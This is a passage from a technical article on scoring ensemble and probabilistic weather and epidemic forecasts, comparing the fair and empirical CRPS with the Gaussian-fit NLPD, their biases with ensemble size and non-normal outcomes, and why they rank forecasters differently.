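Siegert and his co-authors tested the fair NLPD on ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe from 1981 to 2010. They split the 51 members into groups of 10 and 41 to mimic a centre that runs only 10 members for its archive of past forecasts but issues 41 in operation. The 10-member group had an average NLPD of 0.91 nats and the 41-member group 0.76, although both came from the same system. After adjustment to 41 members, the 10-member group's average was 0.74.

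The unadjusted score would also have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the system was worth using. A simple forecast that treated the 30 observed summers as an ensemble scored 0.87, better than the 10-member ensemble and worse than the 41-member one. But with only 30 summers, the standard errors were between 0.11 and 0.22 nats, which the paper acknowledges is too large for firm conclusions.

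The second, much larger test used a 200-member ECMWF experiment from the summer of 2016, with about a million forecast–outcome pairs for each variable and lead time. Five days ahead, four-member ensembles scored worse than the full 200-member ensemble by 1.75 nats for temperature at about 1.5 km altitude and by 1.25 nats for the west–east wind at about 12 km. The fair score reduced the average gaps from nearly 2 nats to less than 0.1.

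The formulas predict a gap of about 1.19 nats for normal ensembles with the correct spread, and a larger one if the spread is too small. Too little spread may therefore explain the larger gap in temperature, but the temperature ensembles were also further from normal. A standard test rejected normality at the 5% level for 64% of them, compared with 38% of the wind ensembles.

The adjustment worked fairly well despite these departures from normality. Where the 200 members had little skewness and normal tail weight, the fair scores of the small and large ensembles agreed almost exactly. Where the members were more skewed or had heavier or lighter tails, the larger ensemble scored better on average, so the adjustment corrected too little, never too much.

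Ensemble size often has a modest effect on real CRPS comparisons. In Ferro's example, adjusting for ensemble size lowered the scores of two seasonal rainfall forecasts from 51 to 49 and from 42 to 39 mm per month without changing their ranking. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), a machine-learning weather model, uses the fair CRPS so that ensembles of different sizes can be compared. At 51 members, switching to the empirical CRPS would change its improvement over each reference forecast by at most 0.56 percentage points.

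### The member that can be anywhere

The fair CRPS has a weakness that is easiest to see when it is written as a sum over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ (|xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − |xⱼ − xₖ|)

The bracket is zero if the outcome lies between the two members or equals one of them. Otherwise it is twice the distance from the outcome to the nearer member.

Suppose four members are 21 °C, the fifth is 40 °C and the outcome is 21 °C. Every pair of members includes at least one equal to the outcome, so the fair CRPS is zero. If the fifth member were 400 °C instead, the fair CRPS would still be zero, but the empirical CRPS would rise from 0.76 °C to 15.16 °C.

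The problem also occurs without such a coincidence. If the highest member is above the outcome, moving it higher never changes the fair CRPS, because its greater distance from the other members exactly offsets its greater distance from the outcome. For an outcome of 21 °C, the members 18, 19, 20, 21 and 100 °C have a fair CRPS of 0.4 °C, the same as the original five. Similarly, if the lowest member is below the outcome, moving it lower doesn't change the fair CRPS.

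Ferro explains why a fair score must not penalize a single stray member. Suppose each member forecasts a rare event with a yes or no. An honest random sample will occasionally contain a single yes when the event doesn't happen. If the score penalized this, a forecaster could avoid the penalty by never including a yes, so the score would reward overconfidence. The CRPS adds up the scores of such yes-or-no forecasts over every threshold, so its fair version doesn't penalize a single member on the wrong side of a threshold.

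In evaluation, the weakness matters little if the members really are random draws. A distribution that produces wild values will produce them for more than one member, and sometimes all the members will be far off on the same side of the outcome, so its average score is worse. The weakness does matter when a machine-learning model is trained to minimize the score, because training won't pull a member back if moving it leaves the score unchanged. With only two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever they bracket the outcome and otherwise depends only on the nearer one, as *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) shows for a model of the upper ocean and sea ice.

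### The almost fair CRPS

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, met this problem while training a weather model at ECMWF. Their solution mixes the two versions of the score:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × empirical CRPS

They set α to 0.95. In the example with a stray member at 40 °C, the score is then 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.038 °C instead of zero. This penalty is small, but it grows with the member's distance from the observation, so the algorithm can lower the score by moving the member closer.

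They were also concerned about arithmetic precision. Training usually stores numbers in 16 bits or fewer to save time, and coarse rounding makes members more likely to equal the outcome exactly. They therefore compute the score as a sum over pairs, like the one above, in which no term can be negative. This avoids losing the small difference between two large numbers to rounding.

The mixture brings back a little of the bias towards narrow ensembles. It multiplies the between-member term by 1 − (1 − α)/m, so the best spread follows from the earlier formula with k set to this value. With α = 0.95, the best spread ratio is 0.95 for two members and 0.98 for four, compared with 0.38 and 0.63 under the empirical CRPS.

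ECMWF needed this because training on large ensembles takes a lot of computing. It trained the version of AIFS-CRPS with a grid spacing of about 30 km on two members, which took about seven days on 128 graphics processors, and a coarser version on four. The trained model can produce any number of independent members, so a bias learned from two-member ensembles would carry over to all of them. For forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, AIFS-CRPS outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times.

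The model became operational on 1 July 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), and it is the basis of the ensemble system AIFS-ENS. ECMWF researchers have kept α at 0.95 in later work, including *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025). Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, list other global models trained on versions of the CRPS, including FGN, FourCastNet 3 and Huracan, as well as uses in regional forecasting and climate modelling. *IRENE* (2026), which predicts rain over Italy from radar images, trains on the almost fair CRPS with ten members. Other work uses the fair version without the mixture, including *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials via Learned Functional Perturbations* (2026), which applies it to models that predict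 the energies of groups of atoms and the forces between the atoms.

### Members that are not independent

A fair score is fair only if the members are independent draws. If all members were copies of one run, for example, the ensemble would effectively have one member, and no useful fair score exists for a one-member ensemble. Ferro shows that a fair score exists for some kinds of dependence and not for others, and that estimating the dependence from the ensemble under test doesn't solve the problem.

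Software that corrects forecasts can introduce dependence unintentionally. Roberts, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, analyses a correction that multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble mean by a constant c. Before correction, the members are perfectly reliable normal draws, so c should be 1. But every corrected member depends on the same ensemble mean, so the c that gives the best fair CRPS is larger than 1. If the predictable part of the weather varies much more than the noise, the best c is 1.58 for five members, 1.24 for ten and 1.04 for fifty.

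When the members are stretched away from their shared mean, the fair CRPS fully rewards the extra distance between them. Stretching increases their distance from the outcome less than drawing them independently from a wider distribution would, because it does not increase the error in the mean. The fair CRPS therefore improves as the forecast becomes overdispersed. In the same setting, the empirical CRPS is best at c = 1, which is the right spread.

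Roberts found the same problem in a neural network that lets members exchange information. His alternative method processes each member separately across forecast days. It improved or maintained the reliability of ECMWF's temperature forecasts several weeks ahead, whether he trained it on 3 or 9 members and whether the live forecasts had 9 or 100.

### Scoring the ensemble or the distribution behind it

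The unadjusted scores are appropriate when the user has only the ensemble members to work with. The scoringrules documentation gives this as the reason for its default, since people generally have to make decisions from the available members and not from an unknown distribution. For example, someone might estimate the probability of exceeding a flood level as the fraction of members above it. A small ensemble makes this estimate imprecise, and the empirical CRPS includes the effect of that imprecision. The documentation also notes that treating the members as the whole forecast distribution gives no probability to outcomes above the highest member.

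Fair scores are appropriate for questions about the system that generated the members. If a developer tests two versions of a model with eight runs each to learn which would be better with fifty, an unadjusted CRPS could favour the version with too little spread. If one system has 10 members and another has 50, the unadjusted scores also mix model quality with the number of runs. When the final ensemble size is known, adjusting the score to that size is more practical than extrapolating to an infinite ensemble.

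A contestant who can choose the members by hand can exploit the fair CRPS. Two members at −1,000 and 1,000 °C always bracket the temperature, so their fair CRPS is always zero, which is better than the expected score of the true distribution. The empirical CRPS of that pair is at least 500 °C.

Hand-picked members can also do well under the empirical CRPS, but only by representing the distribution accurately. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the best m members are the quantiles at (i − ½)/m, for i from 1 to m. With five members, these are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. For a standard normal outcome, they are −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28, and their expected empirical CRPS is 0.578, compared with 0.677 for five random draws from the correct distribution and 0.564 for the full distribution. Their expected fair CRPS is 0.455, which appears better than the full distribution's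 score because the fair CRPS corrects for random sampling, and these members were not sampled randomly.

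## What does the Gaussian fit miss when forecasts or outcomes are not Gaussian?

The Gaussian-fit NLPD uses only an ensemble's mean and variance, so it gives two ensembles with the same mean and variance the same score for a given outcome, even if one is symmetric and the other skewed, or one has a single cluster of members and the other has two. The empirical CRPS usually gives them different scores.

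### Different shapes with the same NLPD

For a large ensemble with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outcomes with mean ν and standard deviation τ, the expected NLPD is

½ ln(2π) + ln σ + [τ² + (μ − ν)²] / (2σ²)

The expected NLPD is lowest when μ = ν and σ = τ, whatever the shapes of the two distributions, so every forecast with the right mean and variance gets the same expected score as the true distribution. The NLPD is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, see some value in such scores, because rankings are easier to interpret when forecasters know which features a score tests. They recommend using several scores together.

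An extreme case is an outcome that is either −1 or +1 with equal chance. One forecaster issues a large ensemble with half its members at −1 and half at +1, which exactly matches the true distribution. Another draws a large ensemble from a standard normal distribution. Both ensembles have mean 0 and variance 1, and every outcome is one unit from the mean, so under the Gaussian fit both always score 0.92 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.42 nats.

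The split ensemble has a CRPS of 0.50. Half its members are at the outcome and half are two units away, so the average distance to the outcome is 1, and the spread term subtracts 0.5. The normal ensemble scores 0.60. The difference between the ensembles would matter to anyone planning for values near zero, because the normal ensemble puts 38% of its members within half a unit of zero, where the outcome never falls.

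The normal ensemble can even get the better NLPD. If the first forecaster places the members at −0.9 and +0.9 instead, the ensemble variance is slightly too small and the NLPD rises to 1.43 nats, just worse than the normal ensemble's 1.42. The CRPS is 0.55, still clearly better than the normal ensemble's 0.60.

Skewed outcomes give a milder version of the same problem. Suppose daily rainfall follows an exponential distribution, with a mean and standard deviation of 1 mm. An ensemble drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has 16% of its members below zero, which is impossible for rain, and gives a 0.13% chance of more than 4 mm instead of the correct 1.8%. It still gets the same NLPD as an ensemble drawn from the exponential distribution.

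The table compares forecasts of the right shape with normal forecasts for three kinds of outcome, each with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the logarithmic score of the true density, without fitting a normal curve.

| Outcomes | CRPS, right shape | CRPS, normal shape | Gaussian-fit NLPD, either shape | Logarithmic score, true density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0.500 | 0.602 | 1.42 | no density |
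| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.526 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Laplace | 0.530 | 0.536 | 1.42 | 1.35 |

The ordinary logarithmic score rewards a forecast for having the right shape. A normal density would score 1.42 in every row, which is 0.42 nats worse than the correct density for the exponential outcomes. Fitting a normal curve removes this reward. The CRPS keeps some of it, but the gain is only about 1% for the Laplace distribution, which could easily go undetected in a small archive.

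Scoring one more feature of the ensemble helps in some cases. The error-spread score, which Pic and colleagues describe, also uses the skewness of the forecast. With forecast mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness γ, it is

(σ² − (μ − y)² − (μ − y)σγ)²

For the rainfall example, the expected score is 4 for the exponential ensemble and 8 for the normal one. For the outcome that is −1 or +1, both ensembles have zero skewness and score exactly 0, so they tie again.

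A simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen shows how much the ordinary logarithmic score depends on the shape of the distribution. They drew outcomes from a normal distribution in one part and from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail, in the other. Four forecasters each fitted a different distribution (normal, log-normal, Gumbel or non-central t) to the mean and standard deviation of 300 past values, and a fifth knew the true distribution. With a million cases, the CRPS and the logarithmic score ranked the forecasters in the same order. With 1,000 cases from the Gumbel distribution, the logarithmic score gave that same order, but the CRPS ranked the forecaster who knew the true distribution third.

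Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore recommend the logarithmic score for checking whether a chosen distribution fits the data. This advice doesn't apply to the Gaussian-fit NLPD. The normal, log-normal and Gumbel forecasts all matched the same mean and standard deviation, so the Gaussian-fit NLPD would have scored them almost identically with any number of cases.

### Outcomes far from the mean

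Outcomes can also have heavier tails than the fitted curve. The table gives the scores of a standard normal forecast for outcomes at increasing distances from its mean. The last column gives the logarithmic score of a Student's t distribution with the same standard deviation. The t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom, here 5, controls how heavy they are. As this parameter grows, the distribution approaches a normal one.

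| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | CRPS | NLPD, normal curve | Logarithmic score, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 8.92 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 5.44 | 18.92 | 8.41 |

As the outcome moves from 4 to 6 standard deviations from the mean, the CRPS rises by 2 and the NLPD rises by 10 nats, which corresponds to the normal density falling by a factor of about 22,000. The t density falls by a factor of less than 9, so a logarithmic score with a heavier-tailed density penalizes distant outcomes much less.

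This affects how modellers fit forecasts as well as how they score them. Suppose a modeller knows the right mean and wants one standard deviation for all forecasts. Suppose also that 99% of the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the other 1% are 6 units above the mean. The best variance under the NLPD is the average squared error, 0.99 + 0.36 = 1.35, which gives a standard deviation of 1.16. The best standard deviation under the CRPS is 1.02. If the unusual outcomes are 12 units above the mean instead of 6, the best standard deviation rises to 1.56 under the NLPD but stays at 1.02 under the CRPS.

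The derivative of a normal forecast's CRPS with respect to σ is 2φ(z) − 1/√π, where z is the outcome's distance from the forecast mean in standard deviations and φ is the standard normal density. Beyond about 3 standard deviations, φ(z) is close to zero and the derivative is about −0.56, so an outcome at 12 standard deviations affects the fitted σ about as much as one at 4. The corresponding derivative for the NLPD is (1 − z²)/σ, which has no lower limit.

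Whether the CRPS fit is better depends on what the unusual outcomes are. If they are faulty thermometer readings, the modeller should want a fit that barely changes because of them. If they are real, a single normal curve can't describe both them and the other 99% of outcomes, so the CRPS fit gives the unusual outcomes almost no probability, while the NLPD fit makes the forecasts for the rest too wide.

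### Fitting normal forecasts to real weather

Gneiting and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they introduced fitting by CRPS in 2005. They corrected two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000 from the University of Washington's five-member ensemble. Each corrected forecast was a normal distribution whose mean was a weighted average of the members plus a constant, and whose variance was a constant plus a multiple of the ensemble variance. They estimated the weights and constants from the 40 most recent days with data and tested the forecasts on 39 days.

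They fitted the correction twice, once by minimising the average CRPS and once by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood finds the values that give the past outcomes the highest density, which is the same as minimising the average NLPD of the corrected curves. The intervals in the table should contain 66.7% of outcomes.

| Quantity and fitting method | Outcomes in the interval | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
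|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, NLPD | 72.7% | 5.92 K | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Temperature, CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 K | 1.606 | 2.487 |
| Pressure, NLPD | 68.1% | 4.92 mb | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.393 | 2.326 |

The NLPD fit gave wider forecasts for both quantities, by 9% for temperature. The CRPS fit was also slightly better on the logarithmic score, even though the NLPD fit had minimised that score on the training data. The differences in score are tiny, and 39 days of weather in one region is a small test, so the difference in width is more convincing.

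Gneiting and colleagues' scores for uncorrected ensembles show how severe the Gaussian-fit NLPD can be. The range of the five temperature members contained only 28.7% of outcomes, instead of the two-thirds expected of a calibrated ensemble. Correction reduced the NLPD from 21.45 to 2.49 nats and the CRPS of the fitted curves from 2.07 to 1.61 K. For pressure, a climatological forecast had about twice the CRPS of the raw ensemble (3.32 against 1.61 mb) but a better NLPD (3.19 against 4.84 nats). Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because it is more robust.

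### When the two fits disagree

A normal curve fitted by NLPD tends to be wider than one fitted by CRPS when the outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, if the outcomes follow a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the normal curve with the best expected NLPD has a standard deviation of 1, and the one with the best expected CRPS has 0.84. The next table gives the percentage of outcomes inside the central intervals of each curve.

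| Stated probability | Best curve under the NLPD | Best curve under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% | 55.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The NLPD curve is far too wide in the middle and about right at 90%. The CRPS curve is better in the middle but too narrow further out.

This example also shows a problem with using the CRPS of a fitted normal curve instead of the CRPS of the members. If the members are drawn from the true Laplace distribution, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1 and an expected CRPS of 0.536. Shrinking the members to a standard deviation of 0.84 lowers the expected CRPS to 0.533. The CRPS of a Gaussian fit is therefore not proper when outcomes aren't normal, although the difference here is small. The NLPD of the same fit stays proper because its expected value depends only on means and variances.

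Real temperatures show the same pattern as the Laplace example. *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) compared the two ways of fitting at 11 sites in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. The study used forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble from 2011 to 2016, at three-hour steps from 6 to 96 hours ahead, which gave 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations. The predicted mean depended on the ensemble mean and the time of year, and the predicted spread depended on the ensemble's standard deviation.

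They fitted a separate model for each of the 311 combinations of site and lead time. To test each model, they split its data at random into ten parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other nine. They did this with three distributions: a normal, a logistic, which has somewhat heavier tails, and a Student's t whose degrees of freedom they estimated from the data.

With a normal distribution, fitting by CRPS and fitting by likelihood gave different forecasts. At an Alpine site, the CRPS fit had narrower 90% intervals at every lead time. At some lead times, its intervals contained too few outcomes, while those of the likelihood fit contained too many. Under both normal fits, too many outcomes fell near the centre of the forecast, and under the CRPS fit too many also fell in the tails. With a Student's t distribution, the two methods agreed almost exactly and calibration was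 much better.

| Shape | Better CRPS than the normal, fitted by CRPS | Better logarithmic score than the normal, fitted by likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 59% of combinations | 82% |
| Student's t | 80% | 97% |

The tails were modestly heavier than a Gaussian's. In three-quarters of the combinations, the estimated degrees of freedom were below about 14 for the likelihood fit and below about 21 for the CRPS fit. The logistic did better than the Student's t for forecasts 18 hours ahead, where the logistic was close to perfectly calibrated and the Student's t had slightly too heavy tails.

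Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated 5,000 forecasts with errors like those at the Alpine site and drew the observations from a logistic distribution with known parameters, repeating this 1,000 times. When they fitted a logistic distribution, both methods recovered the true values on average, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal distribution, both methods gave a larger spread parameter than the true one, partly because a logistic distribution's standard deviation is about 1.8 times its scale. The likelihood fit gave the larger of the two estimates. Even with 50,000 simulated cases, the normal forecasts remained miscalibrated.

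For normal data with one unknown mean and one unknown spread, fitting by CRPS in large samples needs about 5% more cases than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 24% more for the spread. This moderate loss of precision matters mainly when the training record is short.

Gebetsberger and colleagues treat a disagreement between the fits as a sign that the assumed shape is wrong. They advise changing the shape and don't recommend one method over the other. This check takes little extra work for anyone who already has code for both scores. Agreement is weaker evidence that the shape is right, because two fits could agree on the spread of a badly chosen curve by coincidence.

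In their temperature data, models fitted by one score also tended to do best on that score, but this is not a general rule. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) continued training TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, with several different scores. A version trained on one score often ranked below other versions on that score. Landsgesell et al. suggest that the effect of a training score depends on training length and model capacity, but their experiments don't separate these causes.

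### Which approximations approach the true distribution

In the weather examples, the shape of the outcome distribution was unknown. A Bayesian modeller can have a simpler problem, because the model fully determines the distribution and a computer can draw as many members from it as needed. Krüger and colleagues asked which ways of turning those draws into a forecast distribution eventually do as well as the model's exact distribution. They call a method consistent for a score if its excess score over the exact distribution shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows.

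| Approximation | Consistent for the CRPS | Consistent for the Dawid–Sebastiani score | Consistent for the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draws themselves | Yes, if the mean is finite | Yes, if the variance is finite | No density to score |
| Average of the model's own densities | Yes, if the mean is finite | Yes, if the variance is finite | Proved for outcomes in a bounded range |
| Kernel dressing | Under strict conditions | Not in general | Under strict conditions |
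| Fitted normal curve | Only if the distribution is normal | Yes, if the variance is finite | Only if the distribution is normal |

The conditions for kernel dressing concern the width of the curves, the tails of the distribution and the dependence between successive draws. Krüger and colleagues note that these conditions are hard to check in practice. They recommend the CRPS of the draws when the model's own densities are unavailable, because it needs almost no assumptions.

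The Gaussian-fit NLPD is a rescaled version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score. As the ensemble grows, the score computed from the fitted normal curve approaches the model's true Dawid–Sebastiani score, but usually not its logarithmic score. Krüger and colleagues consider this tolerable as long as modellers know they are comparing only means and variances.

The size of the error depends on the shape of the true distribution. In the main simulation, that distribution was a Student's t with 14 degrees of freedom, and a normal density with the right variance loses only about 0.004 nats relative to the true density. For an exponential distribution, the loss is 0.42 nats, about the same as forecasting a normal quantity with 2.3 times the correct standard deviation. More draws don't reduce either loss.

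They also tested the methods on quarterly growth of US gross domestic product from 1996 to 2014. The model let the size of economic shocks switch between two levels, so its forecasts were mixtures of normal distributions. They ran 16 separate simulations of the same model and compared the average scores over 74 quarters. Averaging the model's own densities gave the most stable results under both scores, and usually the best ones. Kernel dressing scores varied widely between simulations when there were few draws.

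### Replacing the normal curve

Kernel dressing is the most direct alternative for an ensemble that comes without densities, because its shape follows the members. It centres a normal curve on each member, with a width that Krüger and colleagues set by the standard rule 1.06 × s × m^(−1/5). For 50 members, 25 at −1 and 25 at +1, the width is about 0.49. If the outcome is +1, the logarithmic score is 0.90 nats, while a standard normal distribution widened by the same rule scores about 1.43, so the score now favours the right shape.

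The disadvantage is that dressing widens the forecast, because it adds the variance of the kernel to the variance of the members. With the same rule, the standard deviation rises by about 26% for five members, 11% for 50 and 1% for 20,000. The widening helps an ensemble that is too narrow and harms one that is already too wide.

Bröcker and Smith expect a fitted normal curve to beat ordinary kernel dressing when an ensemble is roughly normal but overdispersed, and to do worse when a large, accurate ensemble has two clusters. Their method, affine kernel dressing, shifts and rescales the members before dressing them. It estimates the shift, scale and kernel width together from past forecasts, so the dressed forecast can be narrower than the original ensemble. They found it more adequate than the common methods for temperature forecasts at Heathrow and Heligoland. Fitted normal curves were insufficient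 in a test on the Lorenz equations of 1963, a simple chaotic system.

A mixture with a few components is a compromise between using one curve and using 50. It can represent two clusters with fewer parameters than kernel dressing, but the modeller has to choose the number of components, and a small ensemble gives little information for that choice. Gneiting and colleagues thought a single normal curve was enough for their five members, but noted that larger ensembles sometimes suggest more than one peak. They also warned that errors in rainfall or cloud cover are unlikely to be close to normal.

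For small ensembles, a Student's t distribution can replace the normal curve without any past data. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from one normal distribution, uncertainty in the fitted mean and variance gives the forecast heavier tails than a normal curve. The t distribution then has m − 1 degrees of freedom, is centred on the ensemble mean and has scale s√(1 + 1/m). For the members 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, it has 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.73 °C.

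| Outcome (°C) | Gaussian-fit NLPD (nats) | Logarithmic score of the Student's t (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 26 | 8.58 | 5.00 |
| 30 | 21.38 | 7.11 |

For normal outcomes and five-member ensembles with the correct spread, using a t distribution instead of the fitted normal curve reduces the average penalty for small ensemble size from 0.56 to 0.22 nats. Its expected score is also finite for ensembles of two or three members, unlike the normal curve's. But the t distribution still uses only the ensemble's mean and variance, so an ensemble split between −1 and +1 gets the same score as a normal ensemble of the same size, mean and variance.

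Another option is to keep a density forecast but score it with a different penalty. Landsgesell and colleagues include the density power divergence, a family of strictly proper scores with a parameter α. For a forecast density p and outcome y, the score is ∫ p(x)^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α) p(y)^α. As α approaches zero, it becomes equivalent to the logarithmic score.

For any larger α, the penalty for a distant outcome is bounded. With α = 0.5 and a standard normal forecast, outcomes at 2, 4 and 6 standard deviations score −0.18, 0.48 and 0.52. But the score must be computed from the forecast's own density. If it is computed from a normal curve fitted to a non-normal ensemble, misstating the spread can improve the score, as it can with the CRPS of a fitted curve.

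## Why do the two scores rank the same forecasters differently?

The empirical CRPS and the Gaussian-fit NLPD can rank forecasters differently because they penalise wrong spreads differently. The CRPS also gives more weight to quantities that vary more, so the overall rankings can differ even when the two scores give the same ranking on each quantity separately. Rankings from real contests show the first effect, and a calculation with two quantities shows the second.

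### Wide and narrow forecasters in real contests

Dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, predicting deaths in each US state one to four weeks ahead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used these forecasts to inform policy. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani compared how ten leading teams ranked under the logarithmic score and the CRPS, using forecasts from April 2020 to March 2023.

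For every combination of state, date and lead time, they ranked all the teams that had submitted a forecast by score and divided each rank by the number of teams. They then averaged the results for each team. Repeating this with forecast variance instead of a score showed which teams usually issued the widest and narrowest forecasts.

| Team | Place, logarithmic score | Place, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
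| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked on average 2 places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. No team in either group moved the other way, though the places in the table imply that one wide team and two narrow ones didn't move. The pattern is consistent, but it rests on few teams.

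The size of the death counts can't explain these changes in rank, because averaging ranks gives a week with five deaths the same weight as a week with 500. The unequal penalties for too much and too little spread are a likelier cause. But ranking by variance only compares the teams with each other, so it doesn't show whether the widest forecasts were too wide.

The same pattern appeared in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, which covered retail sales. Almost 900 teams forecast many products at several levels of aggregation and several horizons. Each forecast consisted of nine quantiles, values that sales should stay below with stated probabilities. The organisers published the forecasts of the 50 best teams, and Buchweitz and his co-authors ranked them task by task as before. The teams with the widest forecasts did better under the logarithmic score, and those with the narrowest did better under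 the CRPS.

Teams that do well under the CRPS may be overrepresented among these 50. The organisers chose the teams using a weighted and scaled quantile loss, and the CRPS is proportional to the quantile loss averaged over all probability levels.

The third test is the climate-model comparison described earlier, in which narrow forecasts scored better on the CRPS and wide ones scored better on the logarithmic score. It compared altered versions of each model's forecasts and did not rank the models. The 30 models came from CMIP6, an international project that compares climate simulations, and each supplied 195 monthly values at each point on the globe. The observations came from HadEX3, a dataset built from thousands of weather stations.

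### What the tests imply for a Gaussian fit

None of the three tests used fitted normal curves. The Covid-19 teams submitted 23 quantiles per forecast, so Buchweitz and his co-authors had to construct a density from them. They used a piecewise linear density between the quantiles and added exponential tails that matched the two lowest and the two highest. They did the same with the M5 forecasts, but these had only nine quantiles, so the density's shape depends more on the method. For the climate models, they used kernel dressing.

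The exponential tails matter for large misses because the logarithmic penalty grows linearly with the outcome's distance from the forecast under an exponential tail, but quadratically under a normal curve. A Gaussian fit would probably have penalized the Covid-19 teams with narrow forecasts even more for their worst weeks, but the paper doesn't test this.

The researchers also discarded Covid-19 forecasts with equal neighbouring quantiles, which would have produced a spike in the density. Such forecasts are most likely where a team expects very few deaths, so the comparison is probably less informative about small states than about large ones.

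In another part of the Covid-19 analysis, the researchers standardised the outcomes to have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1, then shifted and stretched every forecast to a range of means and variances. The average logarithmic score of the reconstructed densities was not best when their mean and variance matched those of the outcomes, and it was better for forecasts that were too low than for those that were too high by the same amount. Buchweitz and his co-authors attribute the second effect to the forecasts' long upper tails. The Gaussian-fit NLPD would show neither effect, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. It could therefore rank the ten teams differently from the table, especially teams with a bias.

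In the climate test, the NLPD result does not depend on the shapes of the distributions. When the means match, the Gaussian-fit NLPD always penalises a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same ratio.

### Averaging across large and small quantities

Suppose two teams forecast weekly deaths in a large state, where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 100, and in a small state, where the standard deviation is 1. The outcomes and forecasts are all normally distributed, and every forecast has the correct mean. Team A's standard deviation is correct for the large state but half the correct value for the small one. Team B's standard deviation is 1.25 times the correct value for the large state and correct for the small one.

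| Team | Large state | Small state | Summed excess CRPS | Summed excess NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | exact | r = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| B | r = 1.25 | exact | 0.78 | 0.04 |

Team A wins clearly on the CRPS and team B wins clearly on the NLPD, although under both scores A is better for the large state and B is better for the small one. Relative to each state's standard deviation, A's error on the small state is also more serious than B's error on the large state under both scores. If both states had a standard deviation of 1, the excess CRPS would be 0.046 for A and 0.008 for B, so B would win on both scores. But the excess CRPS grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so once the large state varies about six times as much as the small one, B's error adds more to the CRPS than A's.

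The unequal penalties for wide and narrow forecasts have little to do with this result. If A's forecast for the small state had twice the correct spread instead of half, its excess would be 0.09 on the CRPS and 0.32 on the NLPD, and the winner under each score would stay the same.

Bolin and Wallin found this effect in daily counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. They predicted each count from features of the street, such as nearby schools, shops and public transport. Removing about 20 observations with the largest expected counts, fewer than a tenth of the total, cut the average CRPS in half.

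They also tested how often choosing by each score picks the correct model when the size of the outcomes changes over time. They simulated 500 series of 600 values whose typical size rose and fell at random, commonly by a factor of five or more. The competing models assumed too large or too small a spread. Choosing by average CRPS picked the correct model much less often than choosing by the logarithmic score. All these scores are proper, so choosing by any of them would eventually pick the correct model in a long enough series, but a few turbulent periods dominate the average CRPS and make it noisier.

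Missing forecasts make the problem worse. Buchweitz and his co-authors cite an evaluation in which only 28 of 71 Covid-19 teams submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks. If two teams both issue the correct distribution but one skips the large state, that team has an average expected CRPS of 0.56, while the team that forecasts both states has 28.5.

The paper's description of the logarithmic score as unaffected by such gaps holds only for excess scores. The scores themselves are affected because the expected NLPD of a correct normal forecast is 1.42 + ln τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The team with both forecasts averages 3.72 nats and the other averages 1.42. Under either score, a fair comparison should use only the cases that both teams forecast, or measure each team against a common reference on each case.

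### Skill scores and logarithms

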